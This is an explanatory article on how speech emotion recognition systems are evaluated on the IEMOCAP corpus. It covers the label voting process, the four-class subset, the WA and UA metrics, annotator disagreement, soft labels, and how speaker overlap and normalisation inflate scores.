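# Speech emotion recognition on IEMOCAP: what the accuracy scores measure and why live results differ

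## What is IEMOCAP, and how is accuracy on it computed?

Speech emotion recognition (SER) systems take a recording of speech, usually a few seconds long, and return either an emotion category such as "angry" or "sad" or a rating on a numerical scale. The most common scales are valence (how unpleasant or pleasant the state is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). Researchers have proposed using SER in call centres, voice assistants, driver monitoring and mental health care. Most systems learn from recordings that human listeners have labelled, so they learn to predict the emotion other people perceive in a voice, which may differ from the emotion the speaker feels.

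The most used collection of such recordings is the Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture database (IEMOCAP), which a laboratory at the University of Southern California published in 2008. ("Dyadic" means that two people are talking to each other.) For *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), Wong, Talat and colleagues drew a random sample of papers from the main speech, language and machine-learning venues, removed those not mainly about SER, and noted which datasets the remaining 88 used. IEMOCAP appeared in 36 of them (40.91%). The next most common dataset, a German collection of acted speech named EMO-DB, appeared in 17.05%. Among papers from 2016 to 2024, IEMOCAP's share was almost 60%. Of the 88 papers, 16 tested only on IEMOCAP. Two conferences, Interspeech and ICASSP, supplied 68 of the papers, so the figures describe academic speech research, not commercial products.

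### The recordings

For *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded seven professional actors and three senior drama students, five women and five men in all. Each of the five sessions paired a woman with a man and lasted about six hours. Nobody took part in more than one session, and most later testing relies on this.

The actors performed three plays and improvised in eight hypothetical situations. The team chose the three plays, from more than a hundred ten-minute ones, because they called for happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. The actors memorised and rehearsed the plays under an experienced director, who watched for exaggeration and caricature.

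One improvised scene takes place at an airline's baggage desk. The airline has lost a customer's new bag, which cost more than 150 dollars and held important things, and will pay only 50 dollars for it. One actor plays the furious customer, and the other plays an airline employee who stays neutral and tries to calm the customer down. The scenario sheet set the situation and the target emotions, and the actors improvised their lines. In other scenes, a friend has died of cancer, a new parent has to leave a spouse for a year of army service, or someone announces an engagement.

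The actors recorded in studio conditions, sitting about three metres apart, each with a high-quality shotgun microphone pointed at them. One actor at a time wore 53 small reflective markers on the face for the motion-capture cameras. After a pair finished the plays and the scenes, the team moved the markers to the other actor and recorded the material again.

The team then cut the dialogues by hand into turns, continuous stretches in which one actor speaks, and left out short listening noises such as "mmhh". This gave 10,039 turns, 5,255 from the plays and 4,784 from the improvisations. The average turn lasts 4.5 seconds and contains 11.4 words, and the whole corpus lasts about twelve hours. Three evaluators judged each turn, and the emotion with the most votes became its label, regardless of the emotion the scene was meant to produce. For example, an outburst at the baggage desk that was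 meant to show anger is labeled frustration if frustration got the most votes.

### The four-class subset

Most published scores are computed on just over half of the corpus. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, describe how researchers usually discard every turn not labelled neutral, happy, excited, sad or angry, and then merge "excited" into "happy". That leaves 5,531 utterances, about seven hours of speech.

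| Class | Utterances | Share of subset |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,708 | 30.9% |
| Happy (595) merged with excited (1,041) | 1,636 | 29.6% |
| Angry | 1,103 | 19.9% |
| Sad | 1,084 | 19.6% |
| Total | 5,531 | 100% |

Antoniou and colleagues print the counts for sad and angry the other way round. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Transfer Learning from Speaker Recognition and BERT-based models* (Padi, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2022) and *M4SER* (2025) both give them as in the table. The split between happy and excited comes from *M4SER*.

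"Happy" has only 595 utterances and would be by far the smallest class on its own. *Deep neural networks for emotion recognition combining audio and transcripts* (2019) gives balancing class sizes as the reason for merging it with "excited". The two emotions are also close in valence and arousal.

The four-class subset leaves out some turns because the evaluators disagreed and no label won. Most of the other omitted turns are labeled "frustrated", which was one of the five emotions the designers set out to collect and accounts for about a quarter of all turns with an agreed label. A system tested on this subset therefore never has to tell frustration from anger. Some researchers keep frustration as a class. *CLEAR* (2026) uses six classes, with happy and excited separate, and its test set of 1,622 utterances has 381 labeled frustrated and 384 labeled neutral. Four-class and six-class scores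 are both reported as results "on IEMOCAP", but they measure performance on different tasks.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An experiment in *Emotion as a Distribution* (Lin, Yang and Chen, 2026) shows the steps in a typical evaluation. The system uses the transcript as well as the sound, but the procedure is the same for sound alone.

A recognition system first converts the audio into numbers. Researchers used to choose by hand what to measure. *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) describes a competition feature set that starts with 16 basic measurements, including pitch and energy, and adds the rate of change of each. Each of the 32 resulting curves is summarised with 12 statistics, such as the mean and the range, so each stretch of speech becomes a list of 384 numbers. Researchers now more often use a pretrained speech encoder, a neural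 network already trained on a large amount of other speech. The default encoder in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0, produces a row of 768 numbers fifty times a second, or about 225 rows for an average IEMOCAP turn.

Scores depend heavily on the encoder. *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ten encoders on the four-class subset, dividing the data the same way for each. Average recall (defined below) ranged from 52.6% for the weakest to 73.5% for the strongest, the encoder from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

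The rows then go to the classifier, a smaller network that condenses them into a single summary and returns one number for each of the four emotions. The system chooses the emotion with the highest number. Training runs labelled utterances through the classifier and adjusts its weights so that the number for the correct emotion rises. Lin and colleagues allowed up to thirty passes through the training data.

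More passes do not always help, because a classifier can start to fit the peculiarities of its training examples. The researchers therefore set aside one whole session as a validation set and measured performance on it during training. They stopped after seven passes without improvement and kept the version that had performed best. They then ran that version once on the test session, which they had not used for training or for choosing the version.

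One session is a small test set, with two speakers and about 1,100 utterances, so the researchers repeated the procedure until each of the five sessions had been the test set once. This is called cross-validation, and each division of the data is a fold. The published score is the mean over the five test sessions. It describes a training procedure rather than a single finished system, because five classifiers contributed to it, each trained on only part of the corpus.

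Papers combine results from the folds in two ways. *Leveraging Speech PTM, Text LLM, and Emotional TTS for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023) averages the fold scores, as Lin and colleagues do. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) merges the test outputs of all folds and computes the measure once. The two methods can give different results when sessions contain different numbers of utterances for an emotion. Suppose a system correctly labels 5 of 10 angry utterances in one session and 27 of 30 in another. The average of the two recalls is 70%, but the pooled recall is 32 out of 40, or 80%.

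### Five folds or ten

IEMOCAP has no official test set, so researchers have had to choose their own. The dataset's designers marked none of its five recording sessions for testing, although Ma and colleagues treat the sessions as a predefined split. Antoniou and colleagues found two prevalent schemes for speaker-independent testing, in which no test speaker appears in the training data.

| | Five folds, by session | Ten folds, by speaker |
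|---|---|---|
| Test data in each fold | One session (two speakers) | One speaker |
| Usual validation data | Another session (two speakers) | Another speaker |
| Training data | Three sessions (six speakers) | Eight speakers |
| Average test utterances per fold | About 1,106 | About 553 |

In the five-fold scheme, the sessions take turns as training, validation and test data. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes training on sessions 1, 2 and 3, validating on 4 and testing on 5, then training on 2, 3 and 4, validating on 5 and testing on 1, and so on. *Leveraging Speech PTM, Text LLM, and Emotional TTS for Speech Emotion Recognition* instead splits the four sessions not used for testing 8:2 into training and validation data, which leaves more material for training. The test speakers are still new to the model, but the validation set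 no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar voices.

Ten folds give the classifier more training data, and scores are slightly higher. Antoniou and colleagues list results under both schemes for one system, by Zou and colleagues, which labelled 69.8% of utterances correctly with five folds and 71.6% with ten. With ten folds, however, every test speaker has a partner from the same session, and unless that partner is the validation speaker, the training data include the partner's half of the test conversations. Holding out whole sessions avoids this overlap.

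Antoniou and colleagues consider both schemes reasonable and recommend ten folds as the common baseline. In practice, some groups test only on session 5, some use only the improvised turns, and some split the utterances at random, which puts the same speakers in both the training and test sets.

### Recall, precision and the three averages

Every utterance in a test fold now has two labels, the correct one from the evaluators and the one from the system. A confusion matrix counts the utterances with each pair of labels. The matrix below is an invented example with 100 utterances to keep the arithmetic easy. Each row contains the utterances with one correct label, and the columns show which label the system gave them.

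| Correct label | System: neutral | System: happy | System: sad | System: angry | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 75% |
| Happy | 6 | 21 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 70% |
| Sad | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Angry | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Total | 42 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 100 | |
| Precision | 71.4% | 70% | 80% | 50% | | |

Three measures apply to a single emotion:

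- Recall = correctly labelled utterances of the emotion ÷ all utterances of that emotion
- Precision = correctly labelled utterances of the emotion ÷ all utterances to which the system gave that label
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of utterances with a given emotion that the system labels correctly. Ten utterances were angry and the system labelled four of them correctly, so recall for anger is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Precision is how often the system is right when it uses a label. It used the label "angry" eight times and was right four times, so precision for anger is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower one. For anger, it is 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 44.4%. The same calculation gives 73.2% for neutral, 70% for happy and 80% for sad.

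Papers on IEMOCAP condense these figures into one or more of three averages:

- Weighted accuracy (WA) = all correctly labelled utterances ÷ all utterances
- Unweighted accuracy (UA) = sum of the recalls ÷ number of emotions
- Macro-F1 = sum of the F1 values ÷ number of emotions

In the example, WA is (30 + 21 + 16 + 4) ÷ 100, or 71%. UA is (75 + 70 + 80 + 40) ÷ 4, or 66.3%. Macro-F1 is (73.2 + 70 + 80 + 44.4) ÷ 4, or 66.9%. UA is lower than WA because the weak result on anger counts for a quarter of UA but only a tenth of WA, since ten of the 100 utterances are angry. On the real four-class subset, the three numbers tend to be close. For the Whisper encoder, Ma and colleagues report a WA of 72.9%, a UA of 73.5% and a macro-F1 of 73.1%.

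In this literature, "weighted accuracy" means plain overall accuracy, the share of all utterances that the system labelled correctly. The name misleads many newcomers because it suggests a correction for uneven class sizes. It makes sense only as a weighted average of the recalls, in which each recall is multiplied by its class's share of the data. In the example, this gives 0.4 × 75 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 40, which is 71 again. Schuller and colleagues were already using the term this way in 2009, when they glossed weighted average recall as "i. e. accuracy". Unweighted accuracy, also known as unweighted average recall, gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones.

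Not every paper follows this convention. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on 65 utterances with six possible emotions. They report an "unweighted accuracy" of 61.5% for two of the systems, meaning 40 correct answers out of 65, which is called WA in IEMOCAP papers. They also report a "weighted sample accuracy" of 24.6%, for which they weighted each utterance by the inverse of its class's frequency. This is equivalent to averaging the six recalls, so it is UA in IEMOCAP papers. Their "macro-averaged per-class accuracy" of 87.2% sounds like UA too, but for each emotion it also counts as correct every utterance that the system rightly did not give that label. Each mistake therefore counts against only two of the six emotions. Comparing the 61.5% with a UA from IEMOCAP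 would overstate the two systems' UA by 37 percentage points.

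## What counts as a correct answer when listeners disagree?

IEMOCAP's labels come from a small group of raters rather than from the speakers, so accuracy on it measures how often a system agrees with those raters. It does not measure how often the system detects what a speaker felt.

### How three votes become a label

Busso and colleagues asked six students at the University of Southern California, all fluent in English, to judge the recordings. Three students judged each turn. They could choose neutral, anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration or excitement, or choose "other" and describe the emotion in their own words. They could choose more than one emotion. If emotions tie for the most votes, the turn gets no label.

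Four turns from the improvised scene about an engagement show how this works:

| Words spoken | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so excited." | Excited | Excited | Excited | Excited |
| "Um, you–" | Happy | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| "What?" | Happy | Surprised | Excited | None |
| "Don't look at my left hand." | Excited | Happy | Happy and excited | None |

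Researchers merge happiness and excitement after counting the votes, so the last two turns drop out of the four-class subset, even though all three raters heard something cheerful in the last one. Both turns would count as "happy" if researchers merged the two labels first.

The students judged the turns of each dialogue in order, so they knew what both speakers had already said, and they could see the actor's face and gestures. An audio-only system usually gets only the sound of one turn. This difference matters more for some emotions than for others, since people tend to recognise sadness better from sound and anger better from video. Some IEMOCAP turns may be labelled "angry" because of a facial expression, which an audio recording doesn't capture.

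*Stimulus Modality Matters* (2024) tested this with systems built on 14 speech encoders, using labels from people who had heard only the voice, seen only the face, or done both. The speech-only systems had trouble predicting the ratings of people who had seen the face, but did well when trained and tested on voice-only labels. The study recommends voice-only labels for any application that has only speech to work with. MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, has such labels, but IEMOCAP does not.

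Three of the six student raters supplied 93% of the ratings in a portion of about 2,400 improvised turns, according to the counts in Busso and Narayanan's *The expression and perception of emotions*. For much of the corpus, a correct answer is one that at least two of the same three students would have given.

### How far the raters agreed

Listeners' votes produced a single winning emotion in 74.6% of turns, with 83.1% for the improvised scenes and 66.9% for the plays. Busso and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that each improvised scene targeted particular emotions, whereas characters in the plays move gradually from one emotion to another, so many turns fall somewhere in between.

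Raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if the raters had assigned the same mix of labels at random. Kappa for all IEMOCAP turns is 0.27. Based on the vote counts in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), two raters of the same turn agreed about 41% of the time. A kappa of 0.27 implies that they would have agreed about 19% of the time by chance, since (0.41 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19) is 0.27. Their agreement was therefore about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

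Kappa rises to 0.40 on the turns that have a label. Part of this rise is automatic, because the calculation leaves out the turns on which the raters disagreed most. Busso and colleagues also recalculated kappa after merging happiness with excitement and grouping fear, disgust and surprise with "other", and got 0.35 for all turns and 0.48 for those with a label. They describe these levels as fair to moderate and consistent with earlier work on similar tasks.

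The disagreements follow a pattern. For the six most common labels, the votes of the individual raters were distributed as follows:

| Label of the turn | Votes for that emotion | Most common other vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 77% | Neutral or frustration (8% each) |
| Anger | 76% | Frustration (17%) |
| Excitement | 75% | Happiness (16%) |
| Neutral | 74% | Frustration (13%) |
| Frustration | 74% | Anger (11%) |
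| Happiness | 70% | Excitement (18%) |

Raters mostly disagreed about whether someone was angry or frustrated, or happy or excited, and neither distinction exists in the four-class subset. They almost never mistook anger for happiness or excitement.

### How the actors rated themselves

Six of the ten actors later rated their own improvised turns, using the same software and options as the students. The actors' choices matched the majority label 60% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the students. One actor matched the label on only 44% of her turns, while another matched it on 79%, slightly more than the students did on the same turns.

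This comparison favours the students, because their votes had set the label. Busso and Narayanan therefore also compared the raters without relying on a correct answer. They computed kappa for a group of raters before and after adding one more person. Adding a student raised agreement in four of six cases, while adding an actor lowered it in all six, from 0.343 to 0.321 on average. The drop is small, but it suggests that the gap between 60% and 79% is not due only to how the label was set.

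Much of the disagreement seems to be about which word fits. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns and wrote in descriptions such as "irritation" and "shocked", while the students chose it for 1.4%. The actors also tended to use an emotion's name only when the emotion was stronger. When both groups rated the same turns on numerical scales for valence, arousal and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker seems), the actors' ratings differed from the other ratings no more than the students' did.

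Even the actors' self-ratings are not a record of what they felt, because they were performing and knew which emotion each scene was supposed to produce. Busso and Narayanan assume only that self-ratings come closer to what the speaker meant to express, and they warn that listeners' labels may not describe that intention accurately.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for machines?

Busso and colleagues report that, averaged over the emotions, 72% of the raters' votes matched the label. Lin and colleagues report an unweighted accuracy of 76.6% for their strongest system. These numbers measure different things, so 72% is not an upper limit for systems, and a higher score does not show that a system has outperformed people. The measures differ in two ways, which affect the comparison in opposite directions.

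The 72% overstates how well the raters agreed because their own votes determined the labels they are compared with. An emotion becomes the label only if at least two of the three raters choose it, so at least two-thirds of the raters agree with the label on every turn that has one. This rule guarantees most of the 72%. Three people who chose emotions at random would also reach two-thirds on the turns where two of them happened to choose the same one.

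The 72% figure is too harsh on the raters because they had a harder task. They chose from ten options, and the figure is a plain average over nine emotions, so disgust counts as much as neutral even though only two turns are labeled disgust. The published matrix allows a rough conversion to four classes, with happiness and excitement merged. The average is about 79% if votes for emotions outside the four, such as frustration, count as errors, and about 91% if those votes are left out. The second figure is probably too high, since some raters who voted for frustration would have picked the wrong emotion if limited to four. In both figures, the raters' own votes still helped determine the label they were scored against.

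A fairer comparison needs people whose votes did not help set the correct answer. In *Emotion Recognition From Speech With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chernykh and Prikhodko (2017) asked five colleagues from their laboratory to label a random selection of IEMOCAP recordings as angry, excited, neutral or sad. The colleagues practised on eight examples and saw the correct answer after giving each of their own. They got 69% right overall, with an average recall of 70%. The researchers, whose system reached 54% on both measures, thought it unlikely that any model would achieve even 70%.

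Systems have since passed 70%, even with sound alone; the Whisper encoder scored 73.5%. The 70% was a weak estimate of the limit, partly because the five listeners were native Russian speakers judging English speech. Chernykh and Prikhodko cite an experiment with Estonian recordings in which Estonians recognised about 69% of emotions and listeners from other countries did 10 to 15% worse. A system trained on thousands of majority labels also has an advantage over any individual listener, because it learns what the dataset's raters tended to agree on.

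The highest accuracy a system can achieve on IEMOCAP must be below 100%, because each label depends partly on which listeners voted. Suppose 60% of all possible listeners would call a certain turn sad and 40% would call it neutral. Three listeners picked at random would label it neutral by majority vote 35% of the time, and a system that always gave the more common opinion would be marked wrong in those cases. With only three votes per turn, nobody can tell how many IEMOCAP labels differ from the more common opinion in this way, so the limit is unknown.

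Systems make more mistakes where people disagree. Chernykh and Prikhodko's system was right on about 65% of the turns where raters were unanimous, compared with 54% of all turns. Its mistakes also resembled human ones. When it was wrong and a dissenting rater had chosen another of the four emotions, it gave the same answer as that rater in 51% to 74% of cases, depending on the emotion. Random mistakes would have matched about a third of the time. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) found a similar overlap in Emozionalmente, a collection of acted Italian speech. Of the ten pairs of emotions that each system confused most often, at least six were also among the ten that listeners confused most. This was true whether the system learned from the emotion the actor intended or the one listeners heard.

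### From 10,039 turns to 5,531

Disagreement also decides which turns enter the test at all. The counts by Wu and colleagues show how the corpus shrinks to the four-class subset:

| Turns removed | Number removed | Turns left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,039 |
| No emotion won the vote | 2,507 | 7,532 |
| Frustration | 1,849 | 5,683 |
| Surprise (107), fear (40), "other" (3) and disgust (2) | 152 | 5,531 |

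The final subset is 55% of the corpus. The 7,532 turns with a label are 75.0% of the total, slightly more than the 74.6% in the original paper. All three raters agreed on only 2,383 of these turns, and the label on the other 5,149 leaves out a dissenting vote. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that 45.7% of all individual ratings in IEMOCAP are lost, counting both the ratings on turns where no emotion won the vote and the outvoted ratings on the remaining turns.

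This selection makes the test easier than labelling continuous speech. A program that processes a whole phone call has to handle every stretch of it, including those on which three people would give three answers, and it can't identify those stretches in advance. On IEMOCAP, human raters have already identified and removed them. Judging by the accuracy figures for unanimous and divided turns, the removed turns would probably be the hardest of all, but nobody can compute an ordinary accuracy for them because they have no correct answer.

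The selection also shifts the test toward improvised speech. The vote removes a third of the turns from the plays but only a sixth of the improvised ones, so improvised speech rises from 48% of the full corpus to about 53% of the labeled turns.

The frustrated turns do have a label that clearly won the listeners' vote, and researchers leave them out only by convention. Wu and colleagues measured how much this convention raises accuracy. Their four-class system, which used speech and transcripts, labelled 77.6% of turns correctly in the usual test. When they added the frustrated, surprised, fearful, disgusted and "other" turns, its accuracy fell to 57.0%. The system had no label for the added turns, so it got them all wrong, as it would in live use.

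Frustration would still be hard to recognise if the system had a label for it. In an experiment for *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), ten people tried to tell frustrated voices from neutral ones. They were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 55.8% of the frustrated voices and wrongly heard frustration in 25.2% of the neutral ones. All ten had passed every attention check, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their errors. The listeners' majority answer was right on 71 of the 100 clips, while the language models in the study were right on 48 to 50.

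Annotators often disagree on other datasets too. For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), five annotators relabelled samples of 200 utterances from several datasets. In MELD and EmoryNLP, two collections of television dialogue, the most popular emotion usually got only two or three of the five votes, and most of the utterances where it got four or five were neutral. A test that keeps only clear cases therefore leaves out much of ordinary emotional speech.

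### Scoring against the spread of votes

One remedy is to use each utterance's vote shares as its correct answer instead of picking the emotion with the most votes. Researchers call this a soft label. If two raters choose sad and one chooses neutral, the soft label is 67% sad and 33% neutral. An utterance with three different votes gets a third for each emotion, so it can stay in the test. The system also returns a percentage for each emotion, and the score measures how far its percentages are from the raters'.

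The simplest such measure is the total variation distance. It adds up the differences for all emotions and halves the sum, which gives the share of the probability that would have to move for the two sets of percentages to match. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Here are three invented systems judging the turn with two votes for sad and one for neutral:

| | Neutral | Happy | Sad | Angry | Single-label result | Distance |
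|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% | Sad | |
| System A | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% | Correct | 0.28 |
| System B | 30% | 5% | 60% | 5% | Correct | 0.10 |
| System C | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% | Wrong | 0.22 |

Ordinary accuracy counts A and B as correct and C as wrong. When they are scored against the raters' votes, B is clearly the best, and C scores higher than A because A gave almost no probability to neutral, the label one rater chose.

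*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* argues for keeping every utterance and every vote in the test. For example, one IEMOCAP turn received two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. The usual procedure discards it as a tie, even though every vote was for a negative emotion. In the dissertation's experiments on four English datasets, systems trained on all the votes outperformed systems trained only on clear cases under a range of test conditions, including tests with conventional labels.

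Wu and colleagues compared two versions of a system with a fifth class for all remaining emotions, one trained on single labels and the other on soft labels. On turns that had a majority, the single-label version was right 77.7% of the time and the soft-label version 72.3%. But the soft-label version came much closer to the spread of the votes, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.54 against 0.76 (lower is better).

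A system that estimates how uncertain its predictions are could pass the doubtful ones to a person. Wu and colleagues tested whether their systems' predictions were less certain for turns where no emotion had won the listeners' vote. On a scale where random guessing would score about 0.75 and perfect separation 1, the single-label version scored 0.80 and their best method 0.86. Even the best method would leave many ambiguous turns undetected.

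*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of this kind. It examines two speech large language models, which accept a recording and answer in text. Neither model had extra training for the test. The researchers gave each model five different prompts and treated its answers as votes, in imitation of a panel of raters. They conclude that such models trail purpose-trained systems on single labels but "uniquely align with human subjective distributions".

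The IEMOCAP results give this conclusion only limited support. With the simplest prompt or the panel of five, the total variation distance was between 0.45 and 0.47, so almost half of the probability was on the wrong emotions. A system that always put 100% on the winning emotion would do better, with a distance of 0.33 on a two-to-one vote and 0 on a unanimous one. The panel method slightly improved one model and slightly worsened the other. Zhang and colleagues compare the models with purpose-trained systems only on single labels, so they don't test the "uniquely" part of the claim. One of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, had IEMOCAP in its original training data.

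Work on written text suggests otherwise. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared language models' judgements of Reddit comments with those of human annotators. The models could reproduce the labels people chose but not the spread of their opinions. Speech may differ from text, but researchers should check a model's percentages against listeners' actual votes before treating them as a measure of human disagreement.

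There are also good reasons to keep single labels. Many applications have to make one decision, such as whether to transfer a caller to a supervisor. Almost all earlier results on IEMOCAP use single labels, so new systems that dropped them could not be compared with those results. Many datasets do not publish the individual votes, and Zhang and colleagues could use only five of their 35 datasets for this part of the study.

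Percentages based on three votes are also imprecise. An emotion's share can usually only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and a fourth rater could change it considerably. Soft labels can also hide how confident the raters were. Three raters who each confidently choose a different emotion produce the same percentages as three who are all unsure which of those emotions they heard.

The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking. In *VoxEmo*, one prompt asked a model to describe the sound before giving its percentages, and on average over the datasets 93% of the answers were unreadable. *VoxEmo* replaced each unreadable answer with equal percentages for all emotions. On IEMOCAP, this prompt had by far the worst total variation distance (0.68) but the best Kullback–Leibler divergence, because that measure heavily penalizes ruling out an emotion that somebody voted for, which equal percentages never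 do.

Some researchers now report both kinds of score. *AmbER²* (2026) tests a system on the four-class version of IEMOCAP, with one fold per session, and reports accuracy and macro-F1 alongside three measures of how closely the system's percentages match the votes. Readers can compare the system with older ones and also see how it handles turns where the raters disagreed.

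## How much does speaker overlap raise the score?

A system tested on IEMOCAP usually scores 6 to 7 percentage points higher if its training data include other utterances by the test speakers. Researchers call this a speaker-dependent test. The overlap usually comes from splitting the utterances at random into training and test sets.

### How a random split helps

The ten actors contributed an average of 553 utterances each to the four-class subset. If a researcher trains a classifier on a random 80% of those utterances, the training set has about 442 labelled utterances from each actor and the test set has the other 111. The classifier can therefore learn how each actor sounds in each emotion before it is tested.

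This helps because voices differ from one another in some of the same ways that emotions do. Here is an invented example using only pitch:

| Speaker | Neutral | Angry | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 Hz | 150 Hz | Yes |
| B | 190 Hz | 240 Hz | Yes |
| C | 150 Hz | 200 Hz | No |

If speaker A has a pitch of 150 Hz when angry and speaker C has the same pitch when neutral, a classifier trained on speakers A and B can learn that 150 Hz means anger in a voice like A's. It will then label A's test utterances correctly, but it may well label C's neutral speech as angry.

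An emotion classifier can pick up who is speaking without being told, because the output of pretrained encoders contains a lot of information about the voice. In *Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition*, Gat, Aronowitz and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to identify speakers from the output of HuBERT Large, an encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0. It was right 60.7% of the time on a dataset of 1,251 people.

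A random split also puts parts of the same conversation, recorded with the same microphone on the same day, in both the training and test sets. Often the same scripted lines appear in both sets too, which the next section covers. So the extra points don't all come from familiar voices.

### IEMOCAP systems tested both ways

Antoniou and colleagues listed published results with shared speakers and with held-out speakers. Three research groups appear in both lists, so their results can be compared across the two kinds of test, although their systems are now of historical interest. Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021), in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition*, further trained the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders on IEMOCAP. Gat and colleagues did the same with HuBERT and added a step that makes speakers harder to identify. Feng, Ueno and Kawahara (2020), in *End-to-End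 Speech Emotion Recognition Combined with Acoustic-to-Word ASR Model*, combined acoustic features with the internal states of a speech recogniser. The scores are weighted accuracy (WA).

| System | Shared speakers | Held-out speakers | Difference | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, Wang and colleagues | 79.58% | 73.01% | 6.6 points | Ten folds |
| wav2vec 2.0, Wang and colleagues | 77.47% | 70.99% | 6.5 points | Ten folds |
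| HuBERT, Gat and colleagues | 81.0% | 74.2% | 6.8 points | Five folds |
| Feng and colleagues | 75.5% | 68.63% | 6.9 points | Ten folds |

Antoniou and colleagues give five folds for all four shared-speaker scores, but in three of the four rows the score without shared speakers used ten. (Wang and colleagues describe their shared-speaker scores as averages over five random splits.) Ten folds tend to give slightly higher scores than five, so the differences in those three rows would probably be a little larger if every score used five folds.

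The two rows for Wang and colleagues are the best of 14 versions that they tested with both shared and held-out speakers. All 14 scored higher with shared speakers, by 4.8 to 9.4 points and by 6.5 on average. Gat and colleagues report a narrower gap for the smaller version of HuBERT without the added step, which scored 71.2% with shared speakers and 68.9% with held-out ones.

A difference of 6 or 7 points is large compared with the improvements that papers report. Gat and colleagues beat the best earlier speaker-independent score in their comparison by 2.3 points. Their system outscored the HuBERT system of Wang and colleagues under both kinds of test, but it would look worse to a reader who compared its speaker-independent score of 74.2% with the other system's speaker-dependent score of 79.58%.

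None of these comparisons changed only the speakers. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in their depression study, *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* They cut clinical interviews with 189 people into segments and set aside 714 segments by 38 people as the test. They built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first contained nobody from the test. For the second, they replaced 714 segments with other segments by the 38 test speakers. A wav2vec 2.0 system classified 58.74% of the test segments correctly after training on the first set and 97.65% after training on the second.

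The same swap would probably have a much smaller effect on IEMOCAP. Each person in the depression data gave one interview and has one label, so a system that recognises the voice can assign the right label from that alone. Every IEMOCAP actor performs all four emotions, so recognising the actor is not enough to identify the emotion.

### Leaks through normalisation and augmentation

The way researchers prepare the recordings can also leak information about the test data to a system, and one such leak can occur even when they hold out speakers correctly.

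Researchers often normalise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all the features on a similar scale. If they calculate these statistics from the training data, a new speaker with a high voice still has unusual feature values. Calculating the statistics separately for each speaker, from all of that speaker's recordings, removes much of the difference between voices. For a test speaker, this means calculating them from the test recordings.

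Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021), in *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings*, measured the effect and kept test speakers out of the training data in both cases. On IEMOCAP, average recall was 67.2% with statistics for each speaker and 65.8% with statistics from the training data alone. On RAVDESS, where 24 actors speak the same two sentences in different emotions, the scores were 84.3% and 75.7%. They suggest that once the speaker's influence is removed, RAVDESS recordings differ in little but emotion, whereas IEMOCAP utterances still differ in their words.

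This normalisation uses no emotion labels, and some real systems could do it. A call centre with earlier recordings of a customer could calculate that customer's usual pitch. However, the IEMOCAP speakers' averages come from a set in which about 70% of utterances are emotional, and a real customer's earlier calls would probably be mostly neutral. A system that gets a single utterance from a stranger can't calculate such averages at all. The method is also common in careful work: Keesing, Watson and Witbrock, in *Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Spoken Emotion Recognition*, used it for speaker-independent tests on 15 datasets. (The "speaker normalization" in the title by Gat and colleagues is a different technique and doesn't use the test speakers' statistics.)

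Augmentation means adding altered copies of recordings to the training data, for example with background noise, a shifted pitch or a different speed. It is legitimate and can help a lot. In *SISER*, Choi, Kang and Kim (2026) rebuilt an older IEMOCAP system whose designers had made the training set five times larger by adding copies at different speeds. Average recall on unseen speakers was 59.9% with the copies and 51.2% without them.

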